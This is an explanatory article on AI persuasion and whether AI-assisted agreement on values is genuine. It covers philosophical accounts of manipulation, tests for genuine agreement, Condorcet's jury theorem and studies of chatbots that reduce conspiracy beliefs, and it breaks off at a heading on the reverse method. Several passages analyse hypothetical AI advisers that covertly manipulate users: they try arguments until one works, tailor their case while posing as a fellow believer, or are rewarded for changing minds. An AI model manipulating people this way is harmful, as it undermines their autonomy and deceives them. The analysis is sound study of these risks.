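# AI persuasion and genuine agreement on values

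## Postponing value questions and the part AI is expected to play

AI persuasion means changing people's views through communication with an AI system, usually a conversation with a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it). Researchers have measured it on conspiracy beliefs, politics and, in 2026, moral questions. Some philosophers and AI researchers favour leaving humanity's hardest disagreements about values open for now and settling them later with the help of advanced AI. If the same systems can change people's minds, it is unclear how much an agreement reached with their help would be worth.

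Suppose two groups in one country disagree about whether doctors may help a dying patient end her life. Every member of both groups talks to an AI adviser several evenings a week for a year. By the end, nearly all of them support the same law and say they now see the matter the same way. Perhaps the advisers corrected mistakes about what such laws do in practice and explained each side's best reasons in terms the other side could understand. Or perhaps the company that ran the advisers preferred one answer and had them try argument after argument on each person until something worked. A poll at the end of the year would give the same figures either way, and the people themselves might not be able to tell which had happened.

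### Why some writers want to wait

One reason to wait is that even a single person's values are hard to write down. The philosopher William MacAskill gave a deliberately silly example in a 2018 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. Suppose a friend who wants to do him a favour infers his preferences from his behaviour, sees him buy heroin every morning, and concludes that he would like more. To do better, the friend needs some idea of what is good for him, or of what he would want himself to want, and that already takes some philosophy. A whole society's values are harder still, because someone has to decide whether to count everyone's preferences equally or give extra weight to the worst off, and under almost any voting system people can sometimes do better by misreporting what they want.

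The other worry comes from history. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* points out that if people had settled other star systems a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago, they would have taken segregation. Earlier societies also thought they were free of major moral error, so the present society's confidence is weak evidence that it has avoided such error.

Societies at least had the chance to correct those errors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, describes several ways that chance could disappear. Two states could bind themselves to an agreement that lasts indefinitely, even if both come to regret it. A regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and staff itself with fresh copies forever. A religious believer could alter his mind to make his faith much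 harder to shake, then do the same to his children. Greater technological power also makes small moral errors more serious. MacAskill compares the view that pleasure is what matters with the view that getting what one wants is what matters. Today the two views have much the same practical implications, since better health serves both. With few technical limits left, the best world on one view might look quite different from the best world on the other.

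MacAskill responds to all this by deferring the question: "the key thing is to punt it". But he said in the Future of Life Institute interview that telling an obedient and very clever AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He said this despite being sympathetic to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. His fellow philosopher Toby Ord took a similar view in another interview, Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, saying that people need to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst but do not need to discover the fundamental nature of goodness now.

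### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord's best-known version of deferral is the long reflection. In MacAskill's 2018 account, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction to almost zero, then builds a society that keeps as many options open as possible, and then reflects for "a million years or something". In his book *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord suggests a shorter period of centuries or more before any major irreversible change. He wants the reflection to reach a final answer about which future is best. That might be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers. If they do not, it would be the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If some disputes survived even that, Ord would settle for the best available conciliation between the remaining views.

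Few defenders of the long reflection now hold to its timetable. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant it as an exact proposal, and argues that AI might do in a few years the thinking that would take unaided humans a thousand. MacAskill has since made the long reflection one possible form of a broader idea, viatopia, which *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes as a society on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. One condition he lists for viatopia is that its deliberations let better arguments win out over time. Persuasive AI bears directly on that condition, and people disagree about whether a long reflection could survive such AI.

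Another objection comes from the critic Felix Stocker. According to *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that a world with almost no existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. The reflection was supposed to inform those same decisions. The objection seems at least partly right, and MacAskill said in 2018 that the orderly version of the reflection was very unlikely. If so, people will settle some value questions early and in a hurry, with whatever AI they have at the time. The worth of AI-assisted agreement would then matter in the coming years as well as in any later period of reflection.

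### What AI would contribute

AI's most straightforward contribution is better factual information. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research group Forethought, says that much apparent moral disagreement may rest on different beliefs about consequences, or on reasoning errors that people would recognise once they were pointed out. AI seems well suited to clearing up both. It could also supply arguments no human has thought of, and let each person run enormous numbers of simulated reflections from different starting points. MacAskill would prefer AI systems to do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, and perhaps new kinds of morally informative experience, while people keep the judgement about right and wrong or hand it over only gradually.

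Another hope is that AI could mediate between rivals, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI diplomats that broker deals between them. Some good deals fail today because a party would have to reveal a secret that weakens its bargaining position. AI delegates could share the secrets with each other, agree on terms, output only those terms and delete the rest.

An AI system that can explain good moral arguments well can also make bad ones persuasive. A human advocate for a cruel position faces disapproval and a damaged reputation. Jones and Bergen (2024) note in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, that language models face neither, so they could keep arguing for weak or immoral positions under pressure that would make a person stop. Developers can also reward a model directly for changing readers' minds, and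 the model can tailor its arguments to each reader. So MacAskill's division of labour, in which the AI argues and people judge, protects people's judgement only if the AI's arguments do not already determine it.

Much depends on which of these abilities improves faster. Forethought's *AI for Epistemics* argues that AI could make collective reasoning much better or much worse than it has ever been, and that the early direction will compound because people with good tools for thinking are better at choosing their next tools. A reader commenting on the article is more pessimistic, arguing that AI advances fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, as it is in mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people, and that philosophy will lag behind. This asymmetry looks real, because a developer can record within seconds whether a user agreed, millions of times a day, while nobody has a comparable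 measure of whether the user was right to agree on a moral question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still expects AI's effect on reasoning to be positive overall, but warns that people who know AI can argue for anything may stop listening to arguments, including sound ones.

### Facts and values

In the imaginary country, some opponents of assisted dying may object only because they expect families to pressure frail patients. If the advisers persuade them with good evidence that this rarely happens, and they drop their objection, they have changed a belief about facts but not their values. Other opponents may think it wrong to end a life deliberately even when no one applies pressure, and evidence about families doesn't address that objection. If a survey's only question is "should this be legal?", its results don't distinguish the two groups, so a change in support for a policy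 does not by itself show that anyone's values changed.

People also share fewer values than they appear to. Nearly everyone favours health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any goal, so people with very different ultimate aims can want them. Value agreement here means coming to share a view about what matters or how to rank goods.

### Persuasion and manipulation

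Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" for any influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence the listener can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how the listener decides. Someone who was rationally persuaded can say how and why she changed her mind, and she endorses the result, whereas someone who discovers that she was manipulated feels tricked. Other authors draw these lines differently, and Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line. An adviser that tells only true stories of patients dying in pain, and never one of a patient who felt like a burden, is hard to classify because it states nothing false.

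Persuasion also doesn't require intent. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), leave intent out of their definition because AI systems can change beliefs that their makers never meant to change. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish for him to believe this.

Manufactured agreement can occur in more than one of these categories. Agreement is manufactured when someone or something produces it by means that would have worked whatever the merits of the view. Suppose one company's adviser gives forty million people the same reasonable-sounding case, with every step open to inspection. It may have manipulated nobody, but the agreement is still manufactured if the opposite case would have brought the same people to the opposite consensus just as easily. Detecting this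 requires asking not only how many people agree but also whether the process could have led to the opposite view, whether the agreement survives disclosure and later reflection, and whether people reached it separately.

### Convergence and compromise

Two sides can also end a dispute through compromise, where they accept common terms but keep their different values, rather than through convergence, where they come to hold the same values. For example, they might accept a law that permits assisted dying in narrow circumstances and excuses doctors who object. Forethought gives a small example of two neighbours, Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, and each thinks the world has improved. On a cosmic scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good life might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to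 total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in existence as possible.

Forethought expects more from bargains of this kind than from convergence, for reasons that are relevant to the imaginary country. If moral realism is true, the correct view may seem alien to most people, and they may decline to act on it even after hearing the arguments. If it is false, there is no obvious reason for people who start with different views to end up agreeing. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may move far apart with more of it, just as two walkers who leave the same spot on slightly different headings are close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

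If that is right, quick and near-total agreement on a question of pure value should raise suspicion, since honest reflection would more often leave people disagreeing. Such agreement is less suspicious when the dispute was mostly about facts, because better information could settle it. Compromise looks safer in one respect, because nobody has to change their values. But if an adviser talks someone into caring less about something, that person will also accept a worse deal on it.

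### How a study measures a change of mind

Experiments on persuasion mostly report one of two numbers. This example, with invented figures, shows both. A researcher asks 1,000 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that doctors may help dying patients end their lives. Each person is then randomly assigned to talk either to an AI that argues in favour or to the same AI about gardening. Afterwards, everyone answers the question again.

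| Conversation | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues in favour | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| AI discusses gardening (control group) | 40 | 42 | +2 |

The gardeners' two-point shift represents the change that would have happened anyway, for example because of a news story or second thoughts on seeing the question again. Subtracting it leaves a shift of 10 points.

Ten points on this scale cannot be compared directly with half a point on a scale from 1 to 7, so researchers also divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation here is 25, the standardised effect, written *d*, is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4. A shift of 0.6 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, also gives 0.4. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that the average person who heard the argument scores higher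 than about 66 per cent of the control group. But *d* depends on the sample, and in a sharply divided population with a standard deviation of 40, the same ten points give only 0.25. An average shift of ten points could also mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest did not move.

Neither number measures agreement. Suppose the two groups in the imaginary country start at 70 and 30, and the AI moves both up by ten points. The persuasion would count as a success, but the groups would finish at 80 and 40, as far apart as before. To learn whether they had moved closer to agreement, a researcher would have to compare the gap between them at the start and the end, and ask people about their reasons as well as their views on the law.

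## What makes an agreement on values genuine

Suppose a government asks 1,000 citizens whether doctors may help dying patients end their lives, and 900 say yes. The government could treat the result as evidence that yes is the right answer, reasoning that so many people are unlikely to be wrong. Or it could treat the result as authority to act, because the people who will live under the law have consented to it, and leave open who is right. Agreement can serve one of these purposes without the other. Foreign ethicists who separately reach the same answer may provide good evidence, but they cannot consent on the citizens' behalf. Citizens who knowingly let a lottery decide have authorised the outcome, even though the lottery provides no evidence about which answer is right.

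Agreement on a view is evidence that the view is right only to the extent that people are more likely to agree on it when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that good discussion leads people to agree on a sound law 60 per cent of the time and on an unsound one 20 per cent of the time. An observer who starts out thinking the law has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and then learns that people agree on it, should think it three times as likely to be sound as unsound, which is a 75 per cent chance. But if an adviser can get people to agree 95 per cent of the time whether or not the law is sound, the observer learns nothing from their agreement and should stay at 50 per cent.

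Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulating a patient into an operation undermines the validity of her consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Even if the operation is right for her, she has not authorised it. Likewise, if an AI adviser tricked a whole country into accepting a good law, nobody would have properly agreed to it.

### Shared reasons and separate reasons

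The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that an agreement deserves respect when it rests only on "the unforced force of the better argument". *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983) sets out the conditions for reaching such an agreement. Anyone able to speak may join the discussion, question any claim, introduce new ones and express their own wishes and needs, without being stopped by internal or external pressure. Habermas considers a moral norm valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in such a discussion. He also distinguishes talk aimed at mutual understanding from talk aimed at an effect on the hearer. Under that distinction, an AI adviser whose developer rewarded it for changing minds looks suspect even when each of its arguments is sound.

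In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, and that only an oppressive state could keep a whole society attached to one doctrine. They can still reach an overlapping consensus, in which each person accepts the same principles of justice for reasons that come from their own outlook. A Catholic may support religious toleration because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist may support it because he thinks the state should not interfere with belief. Rawls also required publicity, meaning that citizens should be able to know the principles behind their institutions and the full justification for them, so that social order does not depend on illusions.

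Habermas objected in 1995 that Rawls's overlapping consensus might show only that a set of principles is stable, not that it is justified. This matters when an AI adviser tailors its case to each listener. If it gives a Catholic a Catholic argument for assisted dying and an atheist a secular one, the result resembles Rawls's consensus, even though the two have never considered a shared reason. Rawls's *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) allows people to argue from premises they do not hold, but requires them to say so openly. An adviser that presents itself to everyone as a fellow believer breaks that rule.

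### How a person came by her view

An agreement is made up of individual views, and some philosophers of autonomy hold that whether a view is a person's own depends on how she came to hold it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed the condition that she did not resist the view's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be free of self-deception and of influences that would prevent her from reflecting properly. One could apply this to a user of the imaginary country's advisers by showing her the full record of her year of conversations. She may be content with how she changed her mind, or she may be appalled that the adviser tried eleven arguments on her and kept the one that worked.

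Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a harder case. Ann is a philosopher who has developed a deep devotion to her work over many years. Beth is just as gifted but more easy-going. Their dean has brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values. Afterwards Beth reflects on her new devotion and approves of it as wholeheartedly as Ann approves of hers. Mele concludes that Beth is not autonomous in this respect, because the process bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and left her unable to give up the new values.

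If Beth learned that she had been brainwashed and was glad of it, Christman's condition would seem to make the values hers. Christman could reply that the brainwashing also disabled her reflection. But he would then need a way to tell disabled reflection from ordinary reflection, and in Beth's case the only obvious evidence is the history that Mele relies on.

Sarah Buss disputes that manipulation takes away autonomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her argument, a manipulator normally leaves the choice to the target, and people often welcome a little manipulation, as in courtship. The encyclopedia's reply, which seems right for the present purpose, is that someone with false information may still choose but is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen for herself.

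### Hidden influence or induced mistakes

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, and defend the definition with two stories. In one, a woman loves martinis but ought not to drink, and her friends openly put the finest ones in front of her. She knows what they are doing and can weigh it like any other temptation, so they have not manipulated her. In the other, different friends want to keep her sober and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink, and even she thinks this is the better decision. These friends have manipulated her, because they influenced her decision without her knowledge.

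In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, by contrast, people manipulate others by pushing their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they should be, for example by making a belief false or a fear excessive. His "Mistake Account" of 2025 also covers pressure, which gets someone to act against her better judgement. On this view, the martini parade looks manipulative, but the calorie articles do not if they are accurate and relevant.

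The two accounts also differ on some AI advisers. Suppose an adviser announces that it wants the user's support for a law, then keeps pressing her until she tires and gives in. Noggle can call this manipulation, but Susser and colleagues cannot, because nothing is hidden. Now suppose an adviser conceals its aim but uses true and relevant facts to steer her to a view she has good reason to hold. Susser and colleagues call that manipulation, but it involves no mistake, so Noggle cannot. Ordinary usage does not consistently favour either account, because people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative as readily as secret tricks.

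They also disagree about intent. Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if someone means it to be hidden. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever wins a candidate more votes. It could settle on tactics that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. Michael Klenk's account fits such cases better. He defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for the view. An investigator could check much of this in a developer's records, which should show whether the developer rewarded the model for changing minds and whether the reward also depended on accuracy.

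These accounts suggest four tests for genuine agreement, though they conflict too much to yield a single definition of it. Each test detects a fault that at least one of the accounts explains.

### The opposite-direction test

A process that disregards reasons should work about as well for one conclusion as for its opposite. The opposite-direction test is therefore whether the same process could have brought the same people to the opposite view as easily. The test draws on Klenk and on Claudia Mills's remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers".

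A patient's agreement with a surgeon may not be genuine even if the surgeon says nothing false. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. A surgeon who picks whichever wording gets the answer he wants could have got the opposite answer from many of the same patients with the same fact. By contrast, suppose a man says that animal pain doesn't matter but is furious when his neighbour beats a dog. An adviser points out the conflict, and the man changes his view. The adviser probably couldn't have convinced him that the beating was fine, because persuading him depended on something he already believed and not only on the adviser's skill.

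Researchers could run the test by randomly assigning people to equally skilled advisers who argue opposite sides. If each adviser moves people ten points toward its side, the adviser's instructions determine the outcome. If one moves them ten points and the other only two, something besides skill affects the outcome, though not necessarily the merits of the positions. A European audience in 1750 might have been far more easily persuaded by a defence of slavery than by an attack on it. Unequal gains are therefore weaker evidence that an agreement is genuine than equal gains are that it is not.

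The test concerns what other people can infer from the listeners' agreement, not whether the argument they heard was good. An argument can be good even if the advocate could also have argued the other side. A barrister's proof that her client was abroad on the night of the murder is just as good if she would happily have prosecuted him. But if she wins every case she takes, an outsider learns little about the client from her winning this one, and has to examine the proof itself. On a disputed question of value, there is often no proof to examine, only considerations that people weigh differently. Failing the test should count most heavily on these questions, because they give a skilled advocate the most room to persuade.

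### The disclosure test

An agreement passes the disclosure test if people still agree after they learn who was persuading them, how and why. The test follows from Rawls's publicity condition and from the account of Susser and colleagues, who say the woman with the martinis would feel manipulated if she later found out why her friends had posted the articles.

Susser and colleagues use warning pictures on cigarette packets to show when an influence is manipulative and when it isn't. Most smokers who see a picture of a diseased lung can guess that health officials put it there to discourage smoking and that it works partly through fear and disgust, so telling them this would change little. But suppose people learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. They would rightly feel manipulated, although the pictures were the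 same. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks how much a persuader must reveal before an influence stops being hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that people don't need to know the whole psychology of a warning label, but their ordinary assumptions about who is influencing them, and why, must be roughly true.

People may also abandon a well-founded view merely because they dislike its source. Suppose voters learn that an insurance company paid for the adviser that persuaded them to support assisted dying. Many drop the view in disgust, although everything the adviser told them about end-of-life care was accurate. Their change of mind would be no better reasoned than an unthinking conversion. It is therefore more useful to measure people's views after they have had time to recheck the reasons in light of the disclosure than immediately after it. Even then, the test will miss open pressure,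 since a person who gives in to nagging already knows who is nagging and why.

### The reflection test

Later reflection can expose some of that pressure. The reflection test is whether people still hold and endorse the view after thinking about it and hearing the other side. Habermas's rules and Christman's condition both lead to this test. In Habermas's case, the reason is that an agreement nobody had a chance to question has not yet been checked against the better argument.

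The philosopher Michael Cholbi has argued that wearing down someone's self-control can leave her with intentions that do not reflect her considered values. If a man agrees with his adviser at one in the morning, after three hours of patient repetition, and cannot see a week later why he did, his agreement was not genuine. A woman who changes her mind in such a conversation does genuinely agree if she spends the next month reading the law's best opponents and visiting a hospice, still supports the law, and can say which of the opponents' points worry her.

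Mele's Beth is a problem for this test because she would pass it easily. The brainwashers changed the values with which she now reflects. An adviser that talks to someone every evening for years could in principle do something similar slowly and by ordinary means, so that the user comes to review her views by standards the adviser gave her. More reflection of the same kind would not help. It might help to bring in people who never used the adviser, and to check whether the user can still say what would change her mind. That check would reveal the problem in Beth's case, since she cannot shed her new devotion, but it might not reveal a subtler influence.

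### The independence test and Condorcet's arithmetic

A court may doubt one witness but believe twenty who tell the same story. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?* that this confidence assumes the twenty did not simply follow one another or a common leader. The independence test is whether people reached a view through separate reasoning, as when a Catholic and an atheist each find their own way to toleration, or all took it from one source, such as the same adviser. *Artificial Influence* adds that AI could persuade millions of people directly, without the slower process of people persuading one another. It also notes that automated accounts can make a view look more popular than it is, which draws in people who like to conform.

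Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows how independent judgments can make a majority more reliable than any one of its voters. It assumes a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same probability, *p*, of being right, which is above one half, and whether one person is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives the example of three voters who are each right two times in three. The chance that a particular pair is right and the third voter is wrong is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. There are three such pairs, so the chance that exactly two voters are right is 12/27, and the chance that all three are right is 8/27. The majority is therefore right 20 times in 27, or 74 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for each voter alone.

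For any odd number of voters *n*, the same reasoning gives

P(majority right) = Σ (n choose h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ

where *h* is the number of people who are right and the sum runs from a bare majority, (n + 1)/2, up to *n*. With 1,001 people who are each right 55 per cent of the time, about 551 will be right on average. The number typically varies by about 16 either way, so it very rarely falls below the 501 needed for a majority, and the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If all 1,001 follow one adviser who is right 55 per cent of the time, they are right together or wrong together, and the majority is right 55 per cent of the time. The other thousand people have added nothing.

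It doesn't take everyone to do this damage. In one model in the literature on jury theorems, each person copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Applied to the same 1,001 people and the same adviser, it gives these results:

| Share of people who copy the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 5% | about 97% |
| 10% | about 72% |
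| 20% | about 55% |
| Everyone | 55% |

When the adviser is wrong, its followers are all wrong together, and the other people favour the truth by too small a margin to outvote them. This happens once more than one person in eleven follows the adviser. Even if a survey found that four people in five had made up their own minds, the majority would still be hardly more reliable than the adviser.

Estlund argues that voters can share an influence and still be independent, and that following a better judge can help. In his example, the leader is right 80 per cent of the time and two voters each agree with the leader 60 per cent of the time. Each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, up from 55 per cent in a comparison case without the extra deference, and that chance is still 60 per cent when the other voter is right. The example is sound, but it depends on two effects cancelling out. When the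 leader is wrong, the voters are always both right or both wrong, but when the leader is right, they disagree with each other unusually often. There is no reason to expect the same balance among an adviser's users.

His other point is harder to dismiss. People who are right 55 per cent of the time would each do better to follow an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time. If they all follow the same adviser, their agreement may be strong evidence that they are right, but it is no stronger than the adviser's opinion alone, however many of them agree.

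The 99.9 per cent is also too optimistic for any real group. Dietrich and List question Condorcet's assumption of independence for courtrooms and many expert panels in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. People who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a more realistic version, in which a very large group's reliability approaches the chance that the shared facts point the right way, plus half the chance that they point neither way. If the facts point the right way 80 per cent of the time, the wrong way 15 per cent and neither way 5 per cent, the ceiling is 82.5 per cent.

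The test also allows people to discuss their views with each other. Discussion makes their views less independent, but it usually makes each person better informed, and the gain can outweigh the loss. It becomes dangerous when one source supplies most of what everyone discusses.

### If there are no moral truths

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions whose correct answer does not depend on how the group decides. Whether moral questions have such answers is disputed, but some of the argument holds even if they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard the society constructed for itself before the vote would be enough. Each voter could also be trying to judge a fact about herself, such as which law she would endorse on reflection.

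Suppose that 60 per cent of the 1,001 people would on reflection favour the law and 40 per cent would oppose it, and that each has a 70 per cent chance of voting in line with her own reflective view. If their errors are independent, the majority vote matches what most of them would endorse on reflection more than 99 per cent of the time. If they all vote as one adviser suggests, an observer can learn from the result what the adviser favours, but not which side has more support on reflection. So independence still matters, although the vote is now evidence about the voters rather than about morality.

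This version has its own weakness, which is that what a person would endorse on reflection may depend on whom she reflects with. If she would favour the law after a year with one adviser and oppose it after a year with another, there is no settled fact about what she would endorse for the vote to indicate. The value of agreement as consent does not depend on this, because people can authorise a law whether or not it is correct. Trickery spoils their consent in either case.

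### Upbringing and the origins of belief

Someone might object that nearly every value anyone holds would fail these tests. People get their values from parents, teachers, priests and friends, and most people never chose those influences. A child raised in one religion would often have believed a different one just as firmly if raised in it, so the child's belief fails the opposite-direction test.

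Susser and colleagues accept that everyone is influenced by others, and they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in calling an autonomous person "part author" of her own life. The standard therefore has to be whether agreement reached through an AI adviser does better or worse on the four tests than agreement reached through families, schools, churches and newspapers. An adviser could well do better on some of them, for instance if it presents the other side more fairly than most parents do. It starts at a disadvantage on independence, because a country has millions of parents with differing values but may have only a handful of widely used AI models.

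The fact that influence is unavoidable also doesn't excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. He uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. He can't defend the shove by pointing out that some bumping was unavoidable.

Another objection is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. This is correct, and the tests are consistent with it. If a weather forecaster turns out to have tossed a coin, his forecast of rain is not evidence of rain, but it is not evidence of sunshine either. In the same way, learning that an adviser manufactured a country's support for assisted dying is no argument against assisted dying. The case for the law is as strong as it was before the adviser started, and people who want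 to make that case need reasons other than the number who agree. Even if those reasons are good, the government still has to ask the citizens again, without the manipulation, to get their consent.

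## Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Experiments on conspiracy theories can show whether a persuasive AI moves people towards the truth or just towards whatever it argues for, because there is usually a known right answer. Astronauts did land on the moon, for example, and anyone who doubts it can go through the evidence claim by claim. This is much harder to establish for values, because nobody can check a country's answer on assisted dying against a known right one.

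### The 2024 experiment

Many psychologists had come to see conspiracy beliefs as nearly immune to evidence. On one popular account, people hold these beliefs to satisfy a need, such as feeling in control or unique, so facts alone shouldn't change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never seen good enough counterevidence. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. Believers in the same theory may also rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can miss whatever convinced them.

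The researchers tested this in two studies of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, summarized the theory in one sentence, and the person rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50 and randomly assigned the rest to one of two three-round conversations with the model. They told everyone that they were talking to an AI. In the treatment group, the researchers gave the model the person's evidence and told it to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. These conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. In the control group, the model discussed American health care, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.

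In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (*d* = 1.15), and in the second by 12.3 points more (*d* = 0.79). The falls were 21 and 19 per cent of the treatment group's starting belief, hence the widely quoted figure of about 20 per cent. The standardised effects look very large partly because the sample contained only believers, who all started in the upper half of the scale. After the conversation, 27 per cent of the first study's treatment group no longer believed their theory (they rated it below 50), compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Many of the others in that treatment group became less sure.

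In the first study, the researchers contacted people again after ten days and after two months, and average belief in the treatment group had not measurably recovered either time. Even if the 14 per cent who did not reply had gone back to their old views, the effect would have been 12.7 points. People also became less confident in theories the conversation had not covered. Of 15 other well-known theories, belief in the ones a person had accepted at the start fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, and much of that difference remained two months later. The conversation had less effect on people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, but it still lowered their belief by about 6 points.

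A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims that the model had made in a representative set of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The study also happened to test whether the method would reduce belief in any conspiracy theory, true or false, because about 1 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. On average, their belief rose slightly. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only a couple of dozen people, but one would expect this pattern if people were persuaded by the evidence.

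The exact figures may still change. In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the article, and Phelan summarises the warning in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The authors had told the journal that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had put stray rows into the public dataset. They say that a corrected analysis gives results of the same direction, significance and substantive size, and *Science* is evaluating it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two experiments. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, by a separate European team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that chatbots also reduce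 belief in health conspiracies. The basic effect looks secure, at least for people who take online surveys for money. Nobody knows how well it carries over to people who organise their lives around a conspiracy theory, and few of them may want to talk to a debunking chatbot.

### Why tailored evidence gets the credit

Costello said in MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) that the conversations worked because "much of the time, people just didn't have the right information". If so, removing the information should remove the effect. The same three researchers tested this in *Just the facts* (2025), an experiment with 1,297 participants and eight versions of the conversation. Belief fell when the model kept its answers short, when people had to debate it, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers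 told the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that calling the source an expert rather than an AI made no detectable difference, which also suggests that the effect comes mostly from the content.

Part of the evidence for tailoring is that people believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, studied 1,224 Americans who accepted at least one such theory. Among participants who endorsed the "Great Replacement", the idea that a hidden elite is deliberately replacing white populations, 60 per cent of the supporting claims were each made by only one person, so no single leaflet could answer them all. A conversation with the model Claude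 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13 points more than a conversation about working from home did, and by 9 points more than a message that called the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no counterarguments.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested similar conversations when there was little evidence to give, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points relative to the control group in both cases, roughly half the effect in the 2024 study. In the Trump conversations, when almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, the model argued less from facts and more often urged people not to draw conclusions yet. A lack of evidence is also a good reason to be less confident. The results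 fit the tailored-evidence account only loosely, because more was known about Kirk's killer and the effect was hardly any larger. But in both cases the conversations reduced belief by about 6 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did, so something about answering each person individually seems to help even when facts are scarce.

The evidence for lasting change is weaker in the later studies. Rabb and colleagues estimated that about half of the initial effect on belief in antisemitic theories remained after a month. After the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking model were less likely to expect a cover-up when a second gunman appeared two months later. The Kirk experiment had no such effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church, although participants scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

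### The same method in reverse

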